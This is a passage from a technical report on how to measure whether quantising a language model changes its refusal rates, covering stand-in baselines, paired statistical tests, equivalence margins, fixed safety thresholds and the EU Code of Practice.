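For the four weights above, the 4-bit step of 0.10 gives an estimated rounding error of 0.029, close to the actual 0.027. An evaluator could add random noise of this size to the quantised model's weights and measure how much its refusal rate changes. This would show how sensitive the model is to errors of this size, but not whether the real rounding made it safer or less safe.

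### Safeguards against false alarms and missed changes

In August 2026, a researcher registered a study plan with several safeguards that evaluators of refusals could adopt. The planned welfare study tests whether quantisation changes how often a model shows distress or chooses to end a conversation. It compares Qwen3-4B at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits, using plain rounding.

The plan includes a positive control, SmolLM3-3B, which should show a change if the test works. In an earlier study, its attack success rate rose from 34.5% to 44.1% under AWQ, while seven other models showed no similar rise. If the new test detects a change in SmolLM3, a finding of no change in Qwen3-4B becomes more believable. If it does not, the result is uninformative under the plan, because plain rounding may not cause the damage that AWQ did. Evaluators without a reference for a large model can still use a positive control,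 since a small, fragile model fits on modest hardware in both its quantised and original forms.

To limit incoherence, the plan also uses a program to discard answers that are empty, repetitive or use very few different words. The researcher excludes a precision level from the main claims if its perplexity is more than 1.5 times the 16-bit model's or if more than 10% of its answers are invalid. In the bias study by Rath and Maliakkal, the perplexity limit would have excluded Phi-3.5-mini at 3 bits but kept the other two models.

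These limits detect broken models but not working models whose refusals have changed. Kaya's half-error copy of Llama had a perplexity only about 0.5% above the original's, yet it complied with jailbreaks 5.8 percentage points less often. The perplexity limit also requires the 16-bit model's perplexity, while an evaluator can count invalid answers with the quantised model alone.

Finally, the plan pairs each scenario's result at one precision with its result at another, as Kaya does. Llama's answers to 67 of the 400 jailbreaks changed between 16 and 4 bits, 54 towards not complying and 13 towards complying. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would give a standard error of 3.4 percentage points for the difference in compliance. Pairing them reduces it to 2.0, about the same reduction as tripling the number of prompts would give. Pairing also works with a stand-in reference, as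 long as both versions answer the same prompts.

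## Choosing a stand-in reference and estimating the missing gap

An evaluator who cannot run the intended reference has five possible substitutes. Four can supply a score to subtract from the quantised model's score. The fifth, a smaller model of the same family, can supply an estimate of the gap between the reference and the quantised model.

| Candidate | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
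| Highest precision that runs | Answers to any prompt, in the same program as the tested model | The gap to the original |
| Developer's own quantised release | The version the developer checked and recommends | The gap, unless no higher-precision version exists |
| Developer's published scores | A score for the developer's own version | Whether the prompts, settings and scoring match |
| Developer's hosted service | Answers to any prompt from the developer's own set-up | Precision, added filters and later changes |
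| Smaller relative, run at both precisions | A measured gap | Whether the larger model has the same gap |

A developer's quantised release may be closer to the original than someone else's copy with the same number of bits, because the developer could compare it with the original while making it. Careful conversion matters. An earlier study reported that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 10 points lower in INT8 than in FP8, but Kurtić and colleagues reduced the difference to 0.7 points by tuning the conversion. They also recall that people distrusted that model's quantised release until users who compared models' answers rated it almost as highly as the original. Those ratings measure usefulness, so they don't show that the release refuses what the original refused.

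Published scores are useful only if their settings are published too. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces Moonshot's tool for checking other companies' services, gives both. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Moonshot's own service scored 98.4% over 32 attempts per problem, at temperature 1.0 and with up to 98,304 tokens per reply. Moonshot found that wrong decoding settings caused many of the odd scores people reported for K2 Thinking, so an evaluator whose result differs from a published score should check the settings before attributing the difference to quantisation. All three scores on the page measure capability, so an evaluator can use them to confirm that a set-up works but not to fill in a missing refusal rate.

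### Whether a hosted service runs the same model

Moonshot built its tool after finding widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models. The tool first checks that a service enforces the right settings, then runs five benchmarks. One of these is AIME, included because long answers reveal quantisation damage and memory faults that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

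EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes one part of the check, in which a program sends Moonshot's official prompts to another company's service, then compares the reason each reply ended and any calls to outside tools with stored results from Moonshot's service. A safety evaluator could do the same with harmful requests by recording which ones the official service refuses, then sending them to the quantised model.

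A mismatch can have causes other than precision. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of trying to reproduce Moonshot's tool-calling results, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A hosted service may also have a safety filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model. The measured refusal rate then reflects both the model and the filter, so subtracting it from the quantised model's rate would make the quantised model look less safe than it is.

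A permutation test can show whether two services answer differently. Suppose an evaluator sends one harmful request five times to each service, and one service always refuses while the other always complies. If the services were identical, every division of the ten replies into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only two of the 252 possible divisions put all the refusals in one group, so the probability of this result is 2 ÷ 252 ≈ 0.8%. With many requests, the evaluator adds up the differences in refusal rate, then repeatedly shuffles each request's replies between the services to see how large the total would be by chance.

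The test assumes that neither service changes during the test period. A significant result shows that the services differ but not why, and a non-significant one may only mean that there were too few replies to detect a difference.

Counting disagreements without such a test is misleading. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same 16-bit Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its benchmark answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing the program, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. None of these changes significantly lowered accuracy. An evaluator should therefore first measure how often the official service's answers differ between repeated runs.

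### When the highest precision is the worst choice

Kadadekar's rule of using the highest precision available is simple and usually works, but it can fail badly. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on up to 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients. The table gives the percentage accuracy of eight of these models.

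| Model | BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3 | 65.1 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.9 | 61.4 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8 | 11.2 | 81.3 |
| Llama-Poro-2-70B | 90.6 | 6.8 | 90.9 |
| Llama-Poro-2-8B | 70.2 | 46.6 | 68.0 |

For nine of the 14 models, the 8-bit version scored within 0.8 points of BF16 and was closer to it than the 4-bit version was. For the other five, the 8-bit version differed from BF16 by 24 to 84 points. If BF16 had been unavailable, an evaluator following the rule would have compared 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B with the 8-bit version and found a gain of 27.0 points, when the true change was a loss of 3.2. These are capability scores, and nobody has published refusal rates for the same files, but a reference this badly damaged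 would be no use for measuring refusals either.

The most likely cause is a few very large weights. In *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization*, Qin (2024) found weights as large as 93 in the first layers of Llama 3 70B, while the largest weight in the corresponding part of Llama 3 8B was about 0.05. Qin studied 8-bit quantisation in which each row of a weight matrix shares one scale, so a single very large weight can reduce the precision of all the others in its row. Most 4-bit methods instead use a separate scale for each small group of weights. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.02 in each case.

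| Scheme | Largest weight sharing the scale | Step | 0.02 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, one scale per row | 93 | 93 ÷ 127 ≈ 0.73 | 0 |
| 4-bit, small group without a huge weight | 0.05 | 0.05 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.007 | 0.021 |

Qin's experiments support this explanation. Accuracy fell even when only the weights were at 8 bits and the activations stayed at 16, so rounding the activations did not cause the drop. Giving each group of 1,024 weights its own scale in 15 of the model's 560 weight matrices raised average accuracy from 45.4% to 73.4%, about the same as at FP16. Models that others had fine-tuned from Llama 3 70B had the same weakness, since fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

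Qin's explanation fits the results of Saukkoriipi and colleagues well, but applying it to them is an inference, because they did not look for a cause. They used the bitsandbytes library, whose 8-bit method is *LLM.int8()* and whose 4-bit formats use small groups. All four of their 70B models derive from Llama 3.1 or 3.3, and all four collapsed at 8 bits. *LLM.int8()* protects some columns of the weight matrix, but it chooses them by the size of the activations, so it can miss huge weights. Dettmers and colleagues had warned that models might develop new properties that disrupt the method, though they expected this above 175 billion parameters. Llama-Poro-2-8B remains unexplained, because Qin found that Llama 3 8B was not vulnerable.

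In *Anyone else encountering bad quantized(?) performance with Llama3-70B?*, a user named philjd describes 8-bit and 4-bit copies that repeated words and inserted dates at random. philjd suspected quantisation but had no machine that could run the BF16 version. A reply recommends quantising in groups of 64 or 128 weights.

Inference software can cause similar damage. Kübler and colleagues measured a fall from 57.2% to 17.7% for a 4-bit Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM. The loss was much smaller in a spot check of the same file in Transformers, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

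### Checking a stand-in before using it

The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how closely a stand-in matches the original. An evaluator can catch the worst cases without running the original.

The easiest check is to compare the candidate stand-ins with each other. An 8-bit version that scores 27 points below the 4-bit version of the same model is almost certainly faulty. If the developer has published capability scores, the evaluator can also run those tests on each candidate and reject any that scores well below the published results.

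If the original model's weights are public but the model is too large to run, the evaluator can read the weights from disk one matrix at a time and calculate the rounding error. Qin did this for Llama 3.1 405B, which at FP16 was too large for the available GPUs. The largest weight in its worst-affected matrix was 0.98, so there was no sign of the 70B model's problem. Kurtić and colleagues later ran the 405B model and found that the 8-bit integer format worked well at 8B and 405B but caused a noticeable loss at 70B until they adjusted the conversion.

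Two 8-bit formats can also differ in how closely they follow the original even when both score about the same as it does. Kübler and colleagues tested four 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and all scored within about 0.1 points of BF16. The version that rounded only the weights flipped 4.5% of the answers, while the three that also rounded activations flipped 7.5% to 8.7%. If several stand-ins fit in memory, one that rounds only the weights is probably the better choice.

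These checks rule out bad stand-ins but don't measure the gap in refusals, because a version can match the original in capability and still refuse less often.

### Running the original on a sample of prompts

The most reliable way to estimate the gap is to run the original slowly on some of the prompts, either on rented machines or from main memory. The evaluator then runs the stand-in on the same prompts and counts the flips in each direction.

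Kübler and colleagues derive the power of such a paired test, and their formula can be rearranged to give the number of prompts:

N = p × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

Here *p* is the share of prompts on which the label flips and *δ* is the gap to detect. The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Prompts on which the two versions agree add nothing to the difference, so only flips create uncertainty. For a gap of 3 points when 5% of labels flip,

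N = 0.05 × 7.85 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 436

so the test needs about 430 to 440 prompts. More flips or a smaller gap raise the number quickly.

| Labels that flip | 2-point gap | 3-point gap | 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 981 | 436 | 245 |
| 10% | 1,962 | 872 | 491 |
| 17% | 3,336 | 1,483 | 834 |

The 5% row is plausible for an 8-bit stand-in, since 3% to 10% of labels changed between 16 and 8 bits in Kaya's tests. The 17% row fits a 4-bit stand-in better, because Llama 3.2 3B's labels changed on 67 of 400 jailbreaks.

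These figures are slightly optimistic because they use an approximation. With 436 prompts, about 22 labels would flip, and at least 17 of them would have to flip in the same direction for an exact test to give a significant result. A true 3-point gap produces such a split about 73% of the time, so a careful evaluator would use somewhat more prompts.

Item-by-item results are worth asking the developer for because pairing requires them. If the developer publishes only a total, an evaluator who treats the two scores as independent needs about 1,350 prompts for each version to detect a fall from 93% to 90%.

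The evaluator can save time by concentrating on prompts that are likely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness, on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 5,604 questions, the model was right every time or wrong every time. Dropping these would nearly halve the test while keeping 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights. To test refusals, the evaluator could run the stand-in repeatedly and send the original mostly the prompts on which the stand-in's label varies. The evaluator should also include a random sample of stable prompts, because a stand-in that has lost a whole class of refusals might comply with those requests every time. The results should then be weighted to match the full set.

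Once the original has answered some of the prompts, one could simply compare it with the tested model on those. It is often more precise to use the stand-in as well:

estimated change = change from the stand-in on all prompts + gap on the sample

Suppose the tested model and the stand-in answer 2,000 prompts and disagree on 17%, while the original answers a random 400 of them and disagrees with the stand-in on 5%. If the two errors are roughly independent, the 95% margin of error is

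1.96 × √(0.17 ÷ 2,000 + 0.05 ÷ 400) ≈ 2.8 points

A direct comparison on the 400 prompts would have a margin of error of about 4.0 points if the tested model and the original also disagreed on 17% of them. The stand-in helps because it is closer to the original than the tested model is, so a small sample is enough to measure the gap between the stand-in and the original.

This method assumes that the sample represents the full set and that only the precision differs. Running a model from main memory often requires a different program, which could itself change refusals. If a different program is needed, the evaluator should run the stand-in in it too, at least for the sample.

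### Carrying over the gap from smaller models

If the original can't run at all, the evaluator can measure the gap in smaller models of the same family. Athey, Brunborg and colleagues (2024) took this kind of approach in *LABOR-LLM*, which used Llama 2 to predict people's next jobs. They used 8 bits instead of full precision after finding that the 7-billion-parameter model had almost the same perplexity at both precisions (8.184 and 8.161).

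The method assumes that the gap doesn't depend on model size, or changes smoothly with it. That assumption failed in the Finnish results, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.6 points at 8 bits and the 70B model lost 30.2. Using both a smaller and a larger relative doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. In tests by Kurtić and colleagues, the 8-bit integer format worked at 8B and 405B but did not work at 70B without adjustment.

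Several relatives are better than one because they also show how much the gap varies. If *k* models have gaps with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, a 95% range for the next model is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where *t* is 3.18 for four models. The four Q8_0 gaps that Banterhearts measured by string matching average −0.45 points with a standard deviation of 1.17, which gives a range of −4.6 to +3.7. That is about three times as wide as the range of the four gaps themselves. Even this is valid only if the next model resembles the others, and no formula based on models without huge weights could have predicted the collapse of Llama 3.1 70B. The evaluator should combine this method with the weight check.

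### Extrapolating from lower precisions

An evaluator who can run several low-precision versions might draw a line through their scores and extend it to 16 bits. Banterhearts fitted a straight line to each model's refusal rate against its bits per weight. The relationship was statistically significant for only one of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B, which gained about 2.4 points per bit. Extending this slope from Q8_0 to 16 bits would add

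(16 − 8.5) × 2.4 = 18 points

to a refusal rate of 93.2%, for a total of about 111%. A straight line is clearly the wrong shape, because extra bits matter less at high precision.

A curve is more realistic. Kadadekar cites a scaling law for precision by Kumar and colleagues. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to results from many models, and those for precision typically have the damage shrink by a constant factor with each extra bit. If this factor is *r*, and the score falls by Δ between a stand-in at *b* bits and a version at *c* bits, the loss still missing above the stand-in is

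missing loss = Δ ÷ (r^(b−c) − 1)

Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding step. If the damage is proportional to the step, *r* is 2, and if it is proportional to the square of the step, *r* is 4. Suppose the lower version refuses 10 points fewer requests than the stand-in:

| Stand-in and lower version | Missing loss if r = 2 | Missing loss if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 bits | 0.7 points | 0.04 points |
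| 5 and 4 bits | 10 points | 3.3 points |

If the curve is right, the gap between the reference and an 8-bit stand-in is negligible for either value of *r*. For a 5-bit stand-in, the estimated gap depends almost entirely on *r*, which nobody has measured for refusals.

The method also assumes that every version lies on the same smooth curve. With *r* = 4, the formula predicts a BF16 score of 65.0% from the Finnish scores for Llama 3.1 70B at 8 and 4 bits, but the actual score was 95.3%. Refusal rates often rise and fall as precision decreases, and the scaling laws describe how well models predict ordinary text rather than how often they refuse. Extrapolation is therefore the weakest of these methods, and it seems best used only as a rough check on another estimate.

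### What medical trials do without a placebo group

Medical researchers have a similar problem when an effective treatment already exists. Giving some patients a placebo might then be unethical, so a non-inferiority trial compares the new drug with the existing one and asks whether it is worse by more than a set amount. The new drug's advantage over a placebo has to come from an equation:

new − placebo = (new − existing) + (existing − placebo)

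The trial measures the difference between the new drug and the existing one, and older trials provide the difference between the existing drug and a placebo. Adding these two differences is the same calculation as adding the unmeasured gap to the measured change.

It relies on the constancy assumption, that the existing drug still works as well as it did in the older trials. The assumption can fail if, for example, bacteria have become resistant to an antibiotic. A gap measured between an original and its stand-in can also stop being accurate when the program or chat template changes, or not apply to different prompts. A gap measured on AdvBench would be a poor guide to jailbreaks, where Qwen2.5-7B lost far more safety than on plain misuse.

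In a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, careless work can favour the new drug. If patients forget to take their tablets, both drugs look equally ineffective. An evaluation with easy prompts can hide differences between models in the same way. By the judge's labels, every GGUF version of Llama 3.2 3B from Q8_0 down to Q3_K_S refused all the harmful requests, so that test could not have shown any difference among them. Some prompts need to be hard enough that a small weakening in safety would change the result.

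Researchers also have to set the margin before the trial. They usually estimate the smallest benefit the existing drug can be relied on to give, then decide how much of it the new drug may lose. An evaluator can set the margin by taking the total loss of refusals that would be acceptable and subtracting the largest plausible loss in the stand-in.

### Testing for equivalence

Evaluators can use two one-sided tests to show that two versions are equally safe within the margin, since a non-significant difference does not show this. One tests whether the refusal rate has fallen by the margin or more, and the other whether it has risen by the margin or more. If the evaluator can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the versions are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval for the change lies inside the margin.

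The table uses invented results with a margin of 3 points either way. In each case 5% of labels flip and the refusal rate falls by 1 point.

| Prompts | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | 90% interval | Significant change? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2 | −4.7 to +2.7 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | −2.2 to +0.2 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 300 | 200 | −1.4 to −0.6 | Yes | Yes |

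With 100 prompts, the evaluator has learned very little, but a report of "no significant difference" would sound reassuring. With 10,000, the fall is real but smaller than the margin. Kübler and colleagues found a case of the second kind when measuring accuracy. Running Llama 3.3 70B with 8-bit attention and stored intermediate values lowered its accuracy by 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14. The loss was statistically significant, but its 90% interval is about 0.06 to 0.52 points, so the versions are equivalent within a margin of 1 point.

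If 5% of labels flip and there is no true change, showing equivalence within 3 points takes about 480 prompts at 80% power. If the model has lost 1 point, it takes about 770, because the true change is closer to the margin.

A non-inferiority test needs only one of the two one-sided tests. For harmful requests, the evaluator may only want to rule out a large fall in refusals. For harmless ones, the evaluator also needs to check for a large rise, since a model that refuses them more often is less useful. Running one test on each set covers both concerns without treating every increase in refusals as good.

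### How small losses add up

Comparing each version only with the last can hide a large total loss. Suppose the original refuses 92% of harmful requests, and four conversions in a row each reduce this by 3 points:

92% → 89% → 86% → 83% → 80%

Each step looks small, but the last version's refusal rate is 12 points lower than the original's. Medical researchers call the same problem biocreep. Each new drug is slightly worse than the one it replaces, until the newest may be little better than a placebo. This could easily happen with open-weight models, because people convert files that others have already quantised.

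The choice of test affects how likely this is. With 200 prompts and 5% of labels flipping, a test for a significant difference misses a true 3-point loss about 52% of the time. If the evaluator accepts any version without a significant loss, all four conversions would pass about 8% of the time. An equivalence test with a 3-point margin would pass each of them at most 5% of the time, so all four would almost never pass. But smaller losses could still add up. With enough prompts, conversions that each lose 2 points would usually pass, and four of them would lose 8 points in total.

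Comparing every new version with the same fixed reference keeps errors from accumulating. If each comparison has a standard error of 0.7 points, adding up four separate steps gives an error of about 1.4 points, while a single comparison with the fixed reference keeps it near 0.7. An evaluator who may later lose access to the reference should save the reference's answer to every prompt, along with the settings used. The evaluator can then run each new version on the same prompts and compare its answers with the saved ones.

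### Choosing and reporting a baseline

An evaluator can put these methods together in the following order:

1. Identify the exact model that someone quantised, and find out whether a higher-precision version exists. If the developer finished the model in 4 bits, the 4-bit release is the reference and there is no gap to estimate.
2. Work out the cost of running the intended reference, and run it on all the prompts if possible.
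3. Choose the prompts, the scoring method and the largest acceptable loss before looking at any results.
4. If the reference can't answer all the prompts, collect the possible stand-ins. Compare them with each other and with published capability scores, and check the original's weights if they are public. Reject any version that looks damaged, whatever its number of bits.
5. Run the chosen stand-in and the tested model in the same program, with the same template and settings.
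6. Run the original on a random sample of the prompts, using about 430 as a starting point for a 3-point gap. If that is impossible, use the gaps of several smaller relatives and widen the range. Use extrapolation only as a check.
7. Report the measured change, the estimated gap and their sum separately, with the number of flips in each direction. If there is no estimate of the gap, write "unknown", since leaving it out implies that it is zero.
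8. Save the answers to every prompt so that later versions can use the same reference.

The report can be short. This invented example uses the sample sizes and flip rates from the calculation with 2,000 prompts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended reference | Developer's 16-bit release, too slow for the full test |
| Stand-in | Q8_0 copy, with its maker and file checksum |
| Why this stand-in | Matches the developer's published capability scores |
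| Program and settings | Same program, template and scoring for all three versions |
| Largest acceptable loss, fixed in advance | 5 points |
| Tested model against stand-in | 2,000 prompts: 200 refusals lost, 140 gained (−3.0 points) |
| Stand-in against original | 400 random prompts: 12 refusals lost, 8 gained (−1.0 point) |
| Estimated change from original | −4.0 points (95% interval −6.8 to −1.2) |
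| Conclusion | The model refuses less often than the original, and the loss may exceed 5 points |

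## Judging a quantised model without any reference

Someone deciding whether to deploy a quantised model may not need to estimate how much its safety scores differ from the original's. They can instead set a fixed safety standard and test the quantised model against it. This works well for a yes-or-no decision about one model, provided the score itself is accurate. But it doesn't explain a bad score, and it makes it harder to rely on expensive tests run only on the original.

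### The case for a fixed standard

Users talk to the deployed model, so their safety depends on how it behaves. Matching the original is enough only if the original was good enough, and it may not have been. In tests that Emilio Ferrara describes in Tech Policy Press, 24% to 27% of open-ended answers contained stereotypes at each compression level he examined. Any two of those levels differ by at most about 3 percentage points, but all of them exceed a fixed limit of 10%.

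Rules for the most advanced models already work this way. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has developers define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, includes an example tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by solving half the time, regardless of other models' scores, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

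For refusals, an evaluator can base the pass mark on the number of failures that would be tolerable. If a service expects 200 harmful requests a month and its owner would accept at most 10 harmful answers, the model has to refuse or otherwise avoid helping with at least 95% of those requests.

A fixed standard also needs fewer prompts. If the model fulfils none of *n* randomly chosen harmful requests, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true rate is below *f* when

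(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 5% this takes 59 prompts, and for 1% it takes 299. If the model fulfils one request during the test, the numbers rise to 93 and 473. By comparison, showing that two versions are equivalent within 3 points took about 480 prompts in the earlier example, all answered by both versions.

### A model that passes after a fall, and one that fails without one

Two versions from the Banterhearts data show how a fixed and a relative standard can disagree. Suppose the fixed standard requires a model to refuse at least 75% of the 220 harmful requests, and the relative standard allows its refusal rate to fall no more than 5 percentage points below the reference's. Both limits are invented, and the refusal rates come from string matching.

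| | Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S | Phi-2 at Q8_0 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate at FP16 | 93.6% | 58.6% |
| Refusal rate after quantisation | 80.0% | 58.6% |
| Change | −13.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Fixed standard (at least 75%) | Pass | Fail |
| Relative standard (lose at most 5 points) | Fail | Pass |

The number of requests Llama did not refuse rose from 14 to 44, but it still passes the fixed standard. It passes only narrowly, because the lower end of its one-sided 95% range is also about 75%. Phi-2 did not refuse fewer requests than before, but it falls far short of the standard.

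For a decision about deployment, the fixed standard gives the better answer in both cases. If 75% is good enough, Llama's lost refusals are no reason to reject it. If it isn't, the evaluator should raise the threshold, which would be more honest than rejecting Llama because it refused more requests before quantisation. In the other case, the relative standard would approve a model that fails to refuse two in five harmful requests.

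### Whether the score itself is accurate

The scoring method affects whether a model meets a fixed standard much more than it affects a comparison with a reference. Mistral 7B at Q8_0 fails the 75% standard by string matching (23.6%) and passes it by the judge (91.3%), although the two methods give similar losses at Q2_K.

Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) advises against reading its absolute scores as ground truth and bases every claim on differences between conditions, because its automatic classifiers agreed poorly with a judge. Their kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.147 overall and 0.013 on AdvBench. But differences can also mislead, because scoring errors can change with precision, as they did for Llama 3.2 1B. A classifier this inaccurate is therefore a poor basis for a standard that uses either absolute scores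 or differences.

The better solution is to correct the score with hand labels. Let *s* be the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. Then

true refusal rate = (judge's refusal rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose the standard is an 80% refusal rate and the judge labels 82% of answers as refusals. In a hand-labelled sample, the judge correctly labels 98% of the refusals but also labels 25% of the other answers as refusals (*f* = 0.25). The corrected rate is (0.82 − 0.25) ÷ (0.98 − 0.25) ≈ 78%, so the model fails. The sample must come from the quantised model's answers and be large enough to estimate *f* well, which can be difficult if the model rarely complies.

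### What the evaluator gives up

A score below the standard doesn't show whether quantisation caused the failure. If the original refused 95% of requests and the quantised copy refuses 60%, a different format may solve the problem. If the original also refused 60%, the evaluator needs another model or an added safety filter. Testing a second quantised version helps to distinguish the two cases. Phi-2 refused 58.6% of requests at Q8_0 and 55.0% at Q4_K_M, so an evaluator with only those two versions would rightly suspect the original model more than quantisation.

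The evaluator also loses a warning about risks that the test doesn't cover. Llama 3.2 1B's fall of 13.6 points suggests that quantisation disturbed its refusals generally, and a careful evaluator who knew about it would also test other languages, longer conversations and new jailbreaks. An evaluator who saw only the score of 80.0% wouldn't have that reason to test further. The warning isn't reliable, though, as Qwen2.5-7B under GPTQ lost little on plainly worded misuse but much more on jailbreaks.

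The biggest loss is probably that evaluators can no longer justify relying on extensive evaluations of the original model. Under the European Commission's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of large-scale risks. The people who run them should have a doctorate, relevant published work or three years of experience. They also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. METR's example framework is stricter for a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Before offering it to outsiders, the developer would have to verify that thousands of hours of attacks by testers, known as red-teaming, cannot find a jailbreak that works on every request.

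Nobody will repeat such work for each quantised copy. As with OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a finding that the original lacks a dangerous ability probably still holds for the copy, but a finding that testers could not break the original's refusals may not. To rely on a finding about refusals, the evaluator needs evidence that the copy refuses as reliably as the original, which requires a comparison with a reference.

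### Screening by the wording of refusals

Full safety tests take time, so an evaluator might want a quick screen to decide which versions need them. Kadadekar's Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) is meant for this. Chat models tend to open their refusals in a few standard ways, and the index measures how far quantisation has changed these openings. It has four features, shown here with their values for the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B.

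| Feature | What it measures | Change from FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-prefix share | Share of refusals with the most common opening | −0.335 |
| Unique-prefix rate | Number of different openings divided by number of refusals | +0.405 |
| Normalised prefix entropy | How evenly the refusals are spread over the openings | +0.319 |
| Mean refusal length | Average number of tokens in a refusal | +67.9 |

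For each feature, the program takes the size of the change, ignores its direction, and rescales it so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The index is a weighted sum of the four results:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Here φ is the rescaled change, and each weight *w* is proportional to how strongly its feature correlated with lost refusals in the study. Scores below 0.10 count as low risk and scores of 0.40 or more as high. The GPTQ copy in the table scores 0.43, only just in the high band, although it lost more refusals than any other version. The index is therefore a poor measure of how much safety a version has lost, even if it sorts versions well. Because it ignores the direction of change, a model whose refusals became shorter and more uniform would also score higher.

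All ten of Kadadekar's dangerous versions scored at least 0.10, while 23 of the 45 quantised versions fell in the low-risk band. With only ten cases, the lower end of the 95% interval for the detection rate is

10 ÷ (10 + 1.96²) ≈ 72%

The true uncertainty is larger, because the ten versions come from only five models. Kadadekar also set the weights, the rescaling and the cutoffs using the same 45 versions. As a check, he removed one version at a time, refitted the weights and rescaling on the other 44, and scored the one he had removed. The results stayed the same, but this is a fairly weak test, because other versions of the same model remained in the data and he kept the same features and cutoffs. Leaving out a whole model at a time would have shown more about how the index performs on a new model.

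A much simpler rule, which needs only the name of the format, does almost as well on this data. Under this rule, the evaluator fully tests every AWQ and GPTQ version and every GGUF version below Q4_K_M. This flags 23 versions, including all ten dangerous ones, and leaves 22 unflagged, one fewer than the index does. The rule was also chosen after seeing the results, so it may not work elsewhere, but it suggests that the index adds little information beyond the format.

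Kadadekar's program measures every feature as a change from a baseline, so it reports "insufficient data" for a model without one. The raw values mean little without a baseline because models differ in how varied their refusals normally are. An evaluator could use a stand-in as the baseline, but the gap between the stand-in and the real reference would again be unmeasured.

Anyone who has the reference's refusals on the same prompts can also compare the number of refusals from each model. Kadadekar reports that the change in refusal rate detected only eight of the ten versions, while the unique-prefix rate alone detected nine. This is odd, because a fall of at least 10 points in the refusal rate is part of the definition of a dangerous version.

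An attempt to apply the index to other published data exposed another weakness. In a set of jailbreak results, Llama 2 7B refused 79 of 100 requests, always with the same opening, and Vicuna 13B refused none. The comparison was unsuitable because neither model is a compressed copy of the other, but the index still came out as 0.0, or low risk, because a model that never refuses has no refusals to measure. Kadadekar treats this result as insufficient data and warns against using the index to certify models as safe outside the study. An evaluator who uses it should at least check first that the model still refuses some requests.

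### What the EU Code of Practice allows

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The drafting chairs say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they wrote the relevant chapter assuming 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

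The chapter never mentions quantisation. Its glossary says that one model may have many versions, such as fine-tuned versions and versions with different tools or safeguards. A quantised model would presumably count as a version too. The developer's report to the EU's AI Office has to describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ, and the risk assessment has to include widely used versions. A developer that offers a popular 4-bit version should therefore cover it, though the Code does not require it to state the precision.

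The Code reduces testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full risk assessment, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had shown that Opus was safe, it could use that work for the related Sonnet model, provided it applied similar safeguards. A quantised copy is much closer to its original than Sonnet is to Opus, so the clause seems well suited to quantised models.

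For each systemic risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

| Condition | How a quantised version would probably do |
|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen | Usually meets it |
| Its scores on quick benchmarks are no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin | Almost always meets it, since rounding tends to lower scores |
| There are no known differences, including in safeguards, likely to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it higher | Depends on whether anyone has tested its refusals |

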